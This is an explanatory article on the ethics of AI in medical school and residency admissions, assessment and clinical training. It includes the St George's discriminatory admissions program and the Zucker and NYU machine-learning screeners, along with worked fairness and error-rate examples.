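# Ethical Oversight of AI in Medical Education: Admissions, Assessment and Clinical Reasoning

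## How doctors are selected, tested and trained, and where AI comes in

Ethical oversight of AI in medical education covers the checks that schools, hospitals, professional bodies and lawmakers place on AI systems that help choose, examine and train doctors. These systems sort applications, extract grades from transcripts, act as patients in practice examinations, draft clinical notes and suggest diagnoses. Much of the debate concerns human oversight, where a named person can check, correct or overrule an AI output before it takes effect.

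British students usually enter medical school straight from secondary school, while most Americans finish an undergraduate degree first. Much of the evidence on AI comes from the United States. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), whose members include all 163 accredited US medical schools, says in *The Road to Becoming a Doctor* that physician training there takes seven to 15 years.

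### Entry to medical school

Applicants to US schools take prerequisite courses and the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), a standardised entrance examination. Most schools receive applications through a central service that the AAMC runs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical school enrollment surpasses 100,000 in 2025* (2025) reports that 54,699 people applied and 23,440 started medical school in 2025. Because people apply to many schools at once, a school can receive far more applications than its staff can comfortably read. George Washington University's medical school received about 13,000. AAMCNews' *AI will now read your medical school application* estimates that each member of the school's review team handled about 2,500 and spent 20 to 25 percent of their time on the task from July to February.

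Screening is the first sorting of applications into those the school will interview, reject or look at again. Schools organise it differently. According to AAMC's *How Medical Schools Review Applications*, experienced committee members screen applications at Weill Cornell, while at the University of Southern California one screener takes all applicants with a particular MCAT score. Wake Forest uses a formula to put applicants into three groups, and an associate dean and a small committee then review each applicant in the group marked as an academic risk.

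Many medical schools aim for holistic review, judging applicants on experiences and personal attributes as well as grades and test scores. Rosman, Bolger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Updates to the AAMC Electronic Residency Application Service application* that this is now officially called mission-aligned selection. Holistic review takes time, and a few schools now use AI for the first sort of applications, including Zucker and NYU Grossman in New York, according to AAMCNews. Hoover, Greene and colleagues (2025) reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Screening and Selection of Medical School Applicants* that Geisinger's medical school had also used AI on its applications. Admissions leaders told AAMCNews that the systems make recommendations and people decide whom to interview. But a negative recommendation can still end an application if nobody reads the file afterwards.

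Applicants use AI too. Chuck (2026), in *Generative AI in Prehealth Applications*, lists essay feedback, interview preparation and research on schools among their uses. The AAMC accepts that referees may draft recommendation letters with AI, as long as the assessment is their own and they take responsibility for its accuracy. An AI system may therefore sort essays and letters that another helped to write.

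### Clerkships and clinical examinations

Medical school usually lasts four years. Students learn sciences such as anatomy and biochemistry and complete clerkships, which are placements in hospital departments or clinics. Supervising physicians judge how well each student questions and examines patients and works with the team, and the school turns those judgements into a grade. Hospitals later consider these grades when choosing their trainees.

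Schools also test clinical skills in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move through timed stations, often with actors as patients. A student might question an actor about abdominal pain for eight minutes and then explain how to use an inhaler at the next station. Examiners mark each performance against a checklist or rating scale, and faculty set the passing standard. OSCEs take a great deal of staff and actor time, which *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* gives as one reason for the interest in AI. Some AI products, such as the platform Xi (2026) describes in *Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training*, let students rehearse for the OSCE. Schools have also begun to use AI to write exam material and mark answers.

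On the wards, students encounter AI in everyday tools such as ambient AI, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* explains that students who don't have to type can pay more attention to the patient, but that writing the note is also how they practise putting a case together. Many students now ask a chatbot before they ask a teacher or open a textbook, a habit that *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* examines. The student alone then decides whether to believe the answer, and a supervisor may never see it.

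### Residency

In their final year, students apply for residency, the paid specialist training that follows medical school. Each hospital program screens its applications, interviews candidates and ranks those it would accept. Applicants also rank the programs, and the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) uses a fixed algorithm that involves no AI to match applicants with programs based on both sets of rankings. The 2026 Match had 53,373 registered applicants and 44,344 positions, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026). About 93.5 percent of final-year students at US schools that award the MD degree found a first-year post, compared with 56.4 percent of non-US citizens who trained at medical schools abroad.

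Program directors and their faculty choose whom to interview, and they also receive too many applications. Rosman and colleagues write that the AAMC designed its Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) for fewer applications, and that programs came to rely too heavily on academic metrics. The AAMC has since limited applicants to listing ten experiences and given them a formal way to signal interest in particular programs.

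The AAMC states that ERAS uses no AI to sort or evaluate applications. Programs can also review applicants in Cortex, a tool from the company Thalamus that does use AI. Cortex extracts core clerkship grades from transcript files using optical character recognition, which converts images of text into characters a computer can process. It then shows how each grade compares with others within and across medical schools. Cortex also applies AI to personal statements to assess applicant characteristics, starting with interest in an academic career. According to the AAMC, Thalamus does not use AI to score, filter or reject applicants. A misread grade could still make a reviewer think less of a candidate.

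Residency lasts three to seven years. Residents treat patients under the supervision of senior doctors, called attending physicians, and a faculty committee judges the residents' progress. AI is now used in both treatment and evaluation. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (Verghese, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that help residents with diagnosis and others that analyse what faculty write about residents.

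### Rules, trained models and language models

The systems that people call AI differ in how they work and how they go wrong. The simplest sorting programs follow rules that people wrote, such as a minimum test score, so anyone who has the rules can work out why a program sorted an applicant as it did.

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples to predict an outcome, such as whether an applicant will be invited to interview. The school supplies old applications and the committee's decision on each. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions come close to those decisions, and staff then run the model on new applications. The output is usually a number, and applicants who score above a threshold set by the school count as recommended. Because the model is fitted only to past decisions, it will tend to mark down people from certain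 backgrounds if past committees did. Deleting sensitive information such as ethnicity may not prevent this, because other data, such as a surname, can serve as a proxy (a stand-in) for it.

A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, is also built with machine learning, but it is trained on a huge body of general text, so a school needs no archive of past decisions to use one. Staff write instructions, perhaps with a marking scheme, and the LLM returns a summary, a score or a comment. This makes LLMs flexible but rather hard to check. Any bias in the output comes from training that the school did not control, rewording the instructions can change the result, and a fluent summary may include a detail that is not in the file.

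### Measuring errors

Suppose a school tests a screening model on 100 invented applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Committee members have read every file in full, so the school can compare the model's output with their choices of whom to invite.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends, committee would invite (true positive) | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Model recommends, committee would not invite (false positive) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
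| Model rejects, committee would invite (false negative) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Model rejects, committee would not invite (true negative) | 35 | 28 | 63 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Five measures follow from the last column:

- Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right: (21 + 63) / 100 = 84 percent.
- Precision is the share of recommended applicants whom the committee would invite: 21 / (21 + 9) = 70 percent.
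- Recall is the share of the committee's choices that the model finds: 21 / (21 + 7) = 75 percent.
- Negative predictive value is the share of rejections that are right: 63 / (63 + 7) = 90 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of applicants the committee would turn down whom the model recommends anyway: 9 / (9 + 63) = 12.5 percent.

Accuracy alone can mislead. A program that rejected all 100 applicants would be 72 percent accurate here but would find none of the 28 applicants the committee wanted. The problem grows as positives become rarer. Google's teaching material on machine learning describes a useless model that reaches 99 percent accuracy because only one example in a hundred is positive. Negative predictive value needs similar care. The model's value is 90 percent, but rejecting people by lottery would already yield about 72 percent, and the model still missed seven of the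 28.

Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives, so a school has to decide which error is worse. In screening, a false positive wastes some reading time, while a false negative denies an applicant an interview. False positives are more serious in a detector of AI-written essays, because an honest student may be accused when the detector labels a human-written essay as AI-written.

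### Two meanings of fairness

In the table, the model recommends 20 of the 60 applicants in group A (33 percent) and 10 of the 40 in group B (25 percent). It therefore fails a test of equal selection rates, which Google's *Fairness* calls demographic parity. It passes a test of equal error rates, because both groups have a recall of 75 percent (15 of 20 and 6 of 8) and a false-positive rate of 12.5 percent (5 of 40 and 4 of 32).

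If the school now requires equal selection rates and still makes 30 recommendations, it must take 18 people from group A and 12 from group B. In the best case, the two people dropped from group A were false positives and the two added from group B were people the committee wanted. Recall is then 75 percent in group A and 100 percent in group B, so the error rates no longer match.

The conflict arises because the committee would invite a third of group A but only a fifth of group B. Let *p* be the share of a group the committee would invite, *r* the model's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The model's selection rate in that group is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *r* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can match only when *r* equals *f*. Such a model recommends wanted and unwanted applicants at the same rate, as a lottery would. *Algorithmic Fairness*,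 a set of University of Washington lecture notes, similarly says that a reasonably accurate model usually cannot meet both standards unless the groups have the same underlying distribution. Equal recall alone is a weaker requirement, and Google works through an example in which it coexists with equal selection rates.

Equal selection rates can disadvantage the smaller group. In an example from Google, there are 80 majority and 20 minority applicants, and a larger share of the minority applicants are qualified. Accepting 20 percent of each group admits 46 percent of the qualified majority applicants but 27 percent of the qualified minority applicants.

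The choice between the standards depends heavily on how much one trusts the committee. A test of equal error rates counts errors against the committee's decisions, assuming those are correct. If the committee underrates group B, a model can copy its decisions equally well for both groups and pass the test while still underrating group B. Unequal selection rates would show a difference that needs explaining, but not whether it comes from prejudice or a real difference in preparation.

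### Clinical reasoning and reliance on AI

Clinical reasoning is the process by which a clinician gathers findings, weighs possible diagnoses and decides what to do. For example, a 45-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with shortness of breath and a sharp chest pain when she breathes in. She had a cough last week, so the student who sees her thinks of pneumonia. The student asks more questions, examines her and finds that she has no fever, her left calf is swollen, and she took an eleven-hour flight four days ago. A clot may have travelled from her leg to the arteries of her lungs, which can be fatal, so the supervising physician orders a scan to check for one.

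The idea of pneumonia came from pattern recognition, a quick match with familiar cases. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, also describes two slower modes of reasoning. A clinician can work through an organised scheme, here the causes of breathlessness, or can hold several hypotheses and look for findings that separate them, as the student did with the calf. A quick match risks premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives.

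Suppose instead that the student had typed the breathlessness, pain and cough into a chatbot before examining the patient's legs, and the chatbot had listed pneumonia first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it, as when the student sees the swollen calf and treats pneumonia anyway. Deskilling is a clinician's loss of an ability through relying on a tool, as when an experienced physician gets out of the habit of checking for a clot. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because a tool did the work during training, as when the student qualifies without learning to check for one.

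*AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with trainees and deskilling with experienced clinicians. Greengrass makes this division less strict, since a senior doctor is a novice with an unfamiliar condition. Greengrass also points out that a single test without AI may not distinguish a lost skill from one that never formed. An untested prediction is that people relearn a lost skill faster than they learn a new one.

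### Three ethical questions

Using AI along this path raises three ethical questions. Does the system treat applicants, students and residents fairly? Can someone find and correct an error, ideally before it affects an interview, a grade or a patient's health? Do trainees still learn? These questions need separate answers, because a diagnostic aid could be accurate, fair and easy to correct and still leave a new doctor unable to work without it.

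## The St George's admissions program, 1979 to 1988

Doubts about the fairness of automated screening go back to a program that Geoffrey Franglen began writing in the 1970s. Franglen was a chemical pathologist and vice-dean at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where he also assessed applications. According to Lowry and Macpherson's *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), the school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70 percent of those. Most rejections therefore came at the first sorting, based on a written form.

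Franglen wanted to save his colleagues' time and hoped a program would remove the inconsistencies in how they judged applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* (2019), he studied how he and the other assessors chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate them. He then revised it until its results came close to theirs. In 1979 the program and the selection panel both graded that year's applicants, and their results matched 90 to 95 percent of the time. The school's administrators concluded that the program could replace the human selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

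Franglen wrote the rules himself, so the program did not use machine learning, but he did by hand much of what a training procedure now does automatically.

### How the program scored applicants

Applicants to British universities filled in a common form that had no question about race, issued by the Universities' Central Council on Admissions (UCCA). The program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It counted that label and the applicant's sex towards a single score that decided who got an interview.

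IEEE Spectrum reports that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer in clinical pharmacology at St George's, gives consistent figures in a first-hand account. In November 1986 he found William Evans, a junior administrator, entering applications into the program and asked him to mark one candidate as male and Caucasian. The candidate scored 19, but scored 37 when marked as female and non-Caucasian. Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second, so a higher score was worse. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as points taken off a score and in Collier's account they raised it.

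Collier's test changed nothing else in the application, so neither grades nor references could explain the difference. The same test would be hard to run on a human committee, whose members might well recognise a file they had just read. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program.

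### Warnings inside the school

Several people at St George's had a chance to stop the program before 1986. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans raised concerns about discrimination, and his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. According to an internal memo, this was "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", since Collier was known for his interest in racial discrimination.

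IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff noticed that the program gave weight to names and places of birth. They relied on its designer, Franglen, to tell them whether the program was harmful, and he assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

Collier had meanwhile noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed, and suspected that it determined who was invited. He wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking how the school selected students. He received one reply, which did not address his concerns, and West told him in a corridor that Collier would not understand the program. Interviewers could not easily spot the problem themselves, because they met only the applicants the program had selected for interview.

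Franglen walked into the office while Collier was looking at the two scores. Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop at once. By Collier's account, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse".

### The complaint and the commission's finding

Collier took the matter to Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist and fellow senior lecturer who had worked with him on discrimination for years. The next day they wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act 1976, and sent copies to the Equal Opportunities Commission and the dean. According to IEEE Spectrum, however, the two lecturers acted after they heard about the internal review.

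The commission reported in February 1988 that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds, contrary to the Act, through its program and selection process. Lowry and Macpherson report that the finding also covered sex discrimination. Each year, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Sixty people were 3 percent of each year's applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 of them would have received an offer each year. Collier says the school used the program for four years, so applicants may have lost up to 240 interviews in total.

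The remedies were modest. The commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice on the school but decided not to, though Lowry and Macpherson warned that a further incident might lead to prosecution. St George's cooperated with the inquiry and tried to contact people who might have suffered. It offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

### Bias copied from the selectors

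Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program "was not introducing new bias" and only reflected bias already in the system. Their evidence is that the program closely matched the selection panel. Franglen had built it from his colleagues' choices and kept adjusting it until its gradings resembled theirs, and the resulting program penalized non-European names. If the selectors had ignored names, a penalty that large would have moved the program's scores away from theirs. Franglen also told the internal reviewers that the rules came from past admissions.

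The program's match with the panel is damning only in combination with the program's rules. Lowry and Macpherson call the figure a correlation between two sets of gradings, whereas IEEE Spectrum treats it as the share of cases in which the program and panel agreed. On IEEE Spectrum's reading, they disagreed about 5 to 10 percent of applicants, more than the 3 percent who may have lost an interview through discrimination, so a program without the penalties might have matched the panel about as well. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel about three-quarters of the time.

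The 1979 test showed administrators that the program could do what the panel did, but not whether the panel was fair. The same limit applies to the machine-learning models that some US schools now train on past committee decisions. In these models, a penalty like the one at St George's may not appear as a rule that anyone can read.

Franglen had wanted consistency, and the program did treat applicants' names more consistently than the assessors had. Assessors presumably varied in how much they held a name against an applicant, and a lucky applicant might have reached one who did not care. The program applied its penalties to every form.

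### Why a diverse intake proved nothing

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School and 16 percent at the Royal Free, which had the highest share. These figures come from Collier and Burke's own study, published in March 1986, which used the names of students who sat final examinations at 11 London schools between 1982 and 1984. British medical degrees take at least five years, so these students had started by 1979, when people still screened applicants.

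A school can admit more minority students than its neighbours and still discriminate against them, if enough of them apply. Here are two invented schools with 1,200 applicants and 100 places each:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 300 | 60 |
| Minority applicants admitted | 12 (4 percent) | 5 (8.3 percent) |
| Other applicants | 900 | 1,140 |
| Other applicants admitted | 88 (9.8 percent) | 95 (8.3 percent) |
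| Minority share of new students | 12 percent | 5 percent |

School A's minority applicants were less than half as likely to get in as its other applicants, although the school looks better on the last row. School B treated both groups alike. Nobody could have done this calculation for St George's or Westminster in 1986, because the application form did not record ethnicity.

Acceptance rates alone don't allow a proper comparison between ethnic groups, since one group may have better grades or apply earlier. The comparison became much easier after UCCA began recording ethnic origin in autumn 1989, as a result of the commission's inquiry and earlier research. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 and compared the British applicants among them, allowing for examination grades, date of application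 and other differences. White applicants' odds of acceptance (the chance of getting in divided by the chance of being turned down) were still 1.46 times those of ethnic minority applicants. The ratio had been 2.7 among those who applied for entry in 1986.

Surnames mattered more than ethnicity itself. Applicants with European surnames had 1.68 times the odds of those without, and once McManus and colleagues took surname into account, being non-white made no further difference. Neither did the age at which applicants had learned English, or where their parents and grandparents were born. Because a surname is not evidence of ability, it is hard to explain this result by supposing that white applicants were stronger in ways that grades do not capture. McManus and colleagues inferred that selectors were using surnames, one of the proxies in Franglen's program, to identify minority applicants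 and discriminate against them.

Lowry and Macpherson had found the school's relatively good record "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what was happening at other schools. A study of 1990 applications found that a non-European surname was a statistically significant disadvantage at 12 of the 28 British medical schools. At 15 of the other 16, the estimate also showed a disadvantage, but it was not statistically significant. The study found no disadvantage for women, and neither had national studies of applicants from 1981 and 1986. The three-point penalty for women may have been unique to St George's, or too small to show up in national data.

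### What the commission recommended

The commission addressed its recommendations to other schools as well as St George's. Lowry and Macpherson list four:

- Where a program forms part of selection, every member of staff involved has a responsibility to find out what it contains.
- All staff who select students should have training that makes them aware of the risk of discrimination.
- No one person should have sole responsibility for any stage of the process.
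- The UCCA form should ask about racial origin, so that outcomes can be monitored.

The duty to know what a program contains addressed a major criticism of the school, that many staff had no idea what was in its program. According to IEEE Spectrum, many also regarded it as unquestionable. But ignorance was only part of the problem, because Evans knew what the program contained and told his manager, and the internal reviewers could see its rules for names and birthplaces. Staff who understand a program also need to be able to report problems to someone who will act, preferably someone with no stake in it.

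The limit on any one person's control closely fits this case because Franglen designed the program, tested it, and then vouched for it when colleagues had doubts.

Monitoring is the only one of the four that could have exposed the problem without anybody at the school speaking up. A yearly comparison of interview rates by ethnicity, among applicants with similar grades, might have shown the gap after the first round or two, though too late for the people already rejected. Somebody would have had to review the figures, and Lowry and Macpherson suggested the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors.

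They also saw an irony in asking minority applicants to identify themselves on a form for their own protection. McManus and colleagues instead proposed that universities should see only a code number until the interview, so that selectors could not judge anyone by name. Universities could both record ethnicity and hide names, provided that those monitoring the results see applicants' ethnicity and selectors do not. Hiding names would not have been enough at St George's, however, because the program also used place of birth.

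### What happened to Collier and Burke

Collier writes that most of his colleagues vilified and ostracised him. They told him he had brought the school into disrepute, it would be overrun by poor-quality minority students, and he had lost any chance of a professorship. He thought the period was probably easier for Burke, who is Black and, in Burke's words, had never belonged to the school's "white tribe". Camden New Journal's *Roots of racism in a hallowed profession* says that Burke too was ostracised for some years.

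The school adopted the measures that the inquiry demanded. Collier became professor of medicines policy in 1998 and later received a public apology. More than thirty years after the complaint, he published his account online because he had noticed that the school's Black History Month events never mentioned the case. In October 2026 the university, now called City St George's, included the case in its events programme, with a public conversation between Collier and a Professor Sheba titled "Algorithms and Accountability".

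## Screening models at the Zucker and NYU medical schools

Two New York medical schools, the Zucker School of Medicine at Hofstra/Northwell and the NYU Grossman School of Medicine, now use machine learning to do roughly what Geoffrey Franglen did by hand at St George's. Each school trained a model on its past screening decisions, tested how closely the model matched them, and then used it on new applicants.

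Zucker receives more than 5,000 applications a year for a class of about 100. It interviews 700 to 800 people and makes offers to around 300. In *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023) estimate that the first reading takes about 1,665 hours of faculty time, at 20 minutes a file. They wanted to reduce both this time and disagreement between readers. In the 2019–2020 season, applicants with a total evaluator score of roughly 30 to 40 had about an even chance of an interview, so two people with the same score could easily get different decisions.

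### How the Zucker model works

Keir and colleagues started with five years of data on 27,841 applicants. They removed 5,555 who had no recorded interview decision, often because they had withdrawn, and 28 with incomplete data. They used 60 percent of the remaining 22,258 to train the model and 20 percent to tune its settings, and held back the other 20 percent, 4,452 applicants, for a final test.

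The model receives 20 pieces of information about each applicant:

- the best MCAT score, overall grade average and science grade average
- hours spent on volunteering, research, leadership and shadowing clinicians
- numbers of publications and presentations
- the application year and date of submission
- US citizenship, military service and any disciplinary action by a college
- a socioeconomic indicator, and whether the applicant is in the first generation of the family to attend college
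- three yes-or-no flags for African American, Latino and Native American
- any strong connection to the institution, such as a relative who works for the school or its hospitals

The team left out essays and recommendation letters because it could not easily extract them or keep them anonymous. The committee's scoring guide gives both considerable weight.

The model predicts whether the school invited the applicant to interview. Keir and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees through a technique called gradient boosting. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the MCAT score is above a certain value, that ends in a number. The first tree makes a crude prediction, and each later tree corrects some of the error that remains. Together, the trees produce a probability of an invitation.

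Nobody can understand a model like this by reading its trees, so the team calculated SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. For example, an invented applicant might have a predicted chance of 45 percent, compared with an average of 17. The model would predict 30 percent from the MCAT score alone and 25 percent from the grades alone. The MCAT score therefore adds 13 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, an average of 16.5. The grades account for the other 11.5. With 20 inputs, the same calculation averages over far more orderings.

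At Zucker, a higher MCAT score raised the model's prediction, as did being Latino. Not being Latino had no effect. Keir and colleagues conclude that the model makes decisions "for the right reasons", but SHAP values can't establish that. They show how far an input moved the score, and somebody still has to judge whether it should have. SHAP values would have exposed the St George's penalty for surnames, since that program used the surname directly, but they are less useful for detecting proxies. If a committee had favoured applicants from wealthy families, the preference might appear as credit for shadowing hours, which looks reasonable.

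### What 88 percent accuracy means

The model matched the school's decisions for 95 percent of the applicants it had trained on and 88 percent of those in the final test. The gap suggests the model had partly memorised its training cases. In the final test its precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.74.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the approximate results. Let *P* be the number of test applicants the school had invited. The model found 0.74*P* of them and missed 0.26*P*. A precision of 0.63 means it also recommended about 0.43*P* applicants the school had turned down. The errors therefore total about 0.69*P*. This must equal 12 percent of 4,452, or about 534, so *P* is about 769.

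| | School invited | School did not invite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 569 | 334 | 903 |
| Model rejects | 200 | 3,349 | 3,549 |
| Total | 769 | 3,683 | 4,452 |

Because the published figures are rounded, the number of invitations could be between about 725 and 815. Anywhere in that range, the model missed roughly a quarter of the applicants the school invited, and the school had rejected more than a third of those the model recommended. A program that rejected every applicant would have been about 83 percent accurate.

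The model does better on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.93. This means that it scores a randomly chosen invited applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the model ranks applicants well overall, and many of its errors probably lie near the threshold, where the school's own readers were also inconsistent. That is a good reason not to require a yes-or-no decision from the model for every applicant.

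### The 2020–2021 trial

Keir and colleagues next set two thresholds. The model would recommend an interview for applicants above the upper threshold, recommend rejection for those below the lower one, and defer the rest to a human evaluator. They tested this process on the 6,092 applicants of the 2020–2021 cycle in what they call a simulated "real-world" trial, and the model deferred 1,689, or 28 percent. Together, the model and the evaluators reached 96 percent accuracy, with a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.85 and a negative predictive value of 0.97.

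The 96 percent figure overstates the model's accuracy because it includes files the model deferred to a person, and the study treated human decisions as correct. Unless the study compared two separate readings of the same file, the decisions on those 1,689 deferred files could hardly be wrong. Under the same scoring, a model that deferred every application would score 100 percent.

The model was an estimated 94 percent accurate on the files it decided alone, assuming that the decisions on deferred files were all correct. Keir and colleagues write that the algorithm issued 412 invitations and human evaluators issued 583, for a total of 995. At a precision of 0.90, about 100 of those went to people the school would not have invited. At a recall of 0.85, the process also turned away about 158 people the school would have invited. On that assumption, the model made all of these errors, so roughly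 a quarter of its 412 invitations and about 4 percent of its 3,991 rejections were wrong.

However, the paper's table of applicants for the same cycle lists 1,582 people as invited and 4,509 as rejected. That is 587 more invitations than the 995 given in the text, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure is probably the better one for the trial because it fits all the published measures. With 1,582 invitations, the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of 93 or 94 percent instead of 96. The higher figure is also about twice the number of applicants the school says it normally interviews.

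Keir and colleagues argue that the admissions committee can easily absorb a few wrong decisions because the school interviews far more people than it admits. This is true for the school, which will fill its class with able students anyway, but it doesn't help the 158 or so applicants who would have had an interview under the old system.

### Results by group

The disputed table is also the source of the published counts by group, so the rates below need some caution.

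| | Applicants | Invited | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 541 | 208 | 38.4 percent |
| African American | 496 | 146 | 29.4 percent |
| Native American | 36 | 3 | 8.3 percent |
| Women | 3,277 | 784 | 23.9 percent |
| All applicants | 6,091 | 1,582 | 26.0 percent |

Keir and colleagues found that the model recommended rejecting both Latino and African American applicants less often than applicants overall. It recommended interviewing Latino applicants at least as often as average, but African American applicants somewhat less often. A larger-than-average share of African American applicants must therefore have been deferred, which meant that a person read their files. Keir and colleagues note that these comparisons do not account for applicants' qualifications.

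The paper does not discuss the result for women. Their invitation rate was 23.9 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for everyone else, although sex was not one of the 20 inputs. The difference could come from other inputs, the school's decisions or real differences between the applicants, and the published counts are not enough to tell which.

The model did worst with Native American applicants, whom it rejected more often and recommended less often than average. Keir and colleagues think the most likely reason is that there were so few of them in the training data. They propose that a human evaluator review every Native American application, perhaps with a second reader to check the first.

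The proposal would take little time, since reading 36 applications at 20 minutes each takes 12 hours. It is also the only safeguard in the paper that guarantees a person will read a file before the school rejects it. But the team noticed the problem because they had counted this group. The model could be just as unreliable for other small groups, such as military veterans, and the paper gives no results for them.

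### NYU's virtual faculty screener

In August 2018, NYU's medical school announced full-tuition scholarships for every student. Marc Triola, who led the school's AI project, said on the Academic Medicine Podcast that annual applications then rose from about 6,500 to just under 10,000. Screening them by hand took more than 6,000 hours of faculty time a year, or about 36 minutes per application.

Triola's team built what it called a virtual faculty screener, which recommends inviting an applicant, rejecting them or holding the file for further review. GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants* summarises the team's 2023 study. The team trained the model on 14,555 applications submitted between 2013 and 2017 and on the decisions of 99 faculty screeners. Its AUC was around 0.83 for the invite and reject decisions, but only 0.62 to 0.64 for holds, not far above chance. It was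 therefore worst at identifying the borderline cases that most need a human reader.

NYU tested the model more thoroughly than Zucker did. The team first ran it in the background for a full admissions year, hidden from the faculty screeners. It then ran a randomised trial in which either the faculty or the model screened each applicant. GradPilot reports that the trial covered roughly 3,700 applications in 2019 and found no significant difference in the overall rate of interview recommendations.

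Randomisation makes the two groups of applicants alike on average, so the comparison is fair. But two screeners can each recommend a fifth of their pile and still favour quite different people, which cannot be detected here because no applicant in this comparison went through both. The background test was better suited to checking this. Triola says that the team also compared recommendations by gender and for groups underrepresented in medicine, and that it was "really thrilled" with how accurately the model replicated the faculty.

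GradPilot quotes Triola saying that the model includes the "collective biases, flaws, strengths, and performance" of the faculty it learned from. On the podcast, he said it was not a magical cure for bias in past screening, but that he was confident in the faculty's record. His confidence matters because none of NYU's tests could show whether the faculty had been right.

### A residency model that looked for missed applicants

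Another NYU team applied similar methods to residency applications. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Decision Support Tool* (2021) covers 8,243 applicants to one large internal medicine program over three cycles, of whom 1,235 were invited to interview. The model, also built with gradient boosting, used more than 60 inputs, including demographics, experiences and academic results, and had an AUC of 0.95.

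Jesse Burk-Rafel, a hospital physician who helped develop the model, explained on the Academic Medicine Podcast's *Using Machine Learning in Residency Applicant Screening* (2021) that AUC makes a model look slightly better than it is when most applicants get no invitation. He preferred a measure close to average precision, on which the model scored 0.76. Guessing would have scored 0.15, the share of applicants the program invited.

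In Burk-Rafel's example, a program with 2,000 applications and 300 interview places could use the model to set aside about 1,500 applicants and leave 500 for careful reading. The model's negative predictive value would be 98 percent, which he described as very few misses. At the 91 percent recall he quoted, the model would miss about 27 of the 300 people the program would otherwise have invited.

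His program's directors instead reviewed applications in their usual way first, then used the model to look for good candidates among those they had turned down. They invited 20 of these applicants in the 2021 cycle. Looking back, the directors found that they had often passed over these applicants because of a less prestigious medical school or a lower licensing exam score.

This arrangement is much safer for applicants, because nobody loses an interview through the software alone. But it saves no work, since people still have to read every application first. To save the 6,000 hours, a school has to let the model screen out some applicants.

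The team also retrained the model without US licensing exam scores, and the AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, so other inputs evidently contained much of the same information. The team kept the demographic inputs, so the experiment does not show how removing them would affect the model, a question that became pressing for medical schools two years later.

### Race as an input after SFFA v. Harvard

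In June 2023, four months after the Zucker paper appeared, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) v. Harvard*. The Court found that both systems violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard to private institutions that take federal money, which include Harvard and, generally, private medical schools.

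According to the AAMC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the ruling means that medical schools cannot consider an applicant's race in admissions decisions made to increase diversity. They may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, as long as any credit is for an individual quality, such as determination, or a goal, such as practising in an underserved community.

A yes-or-no flag cannot make that distinction. The Zucker model did not use essays, so it gave credit to applicants marked as Latino regardless of what they had written. The preference was deliberate. Keir and colleagues argued that a diverse class improves training and that doctors from underrepresented minorities are more likely to serve communities that lack care. Even if they are right, a school that used the 2023 version on new applicants today would almost certainly be breaking the law.

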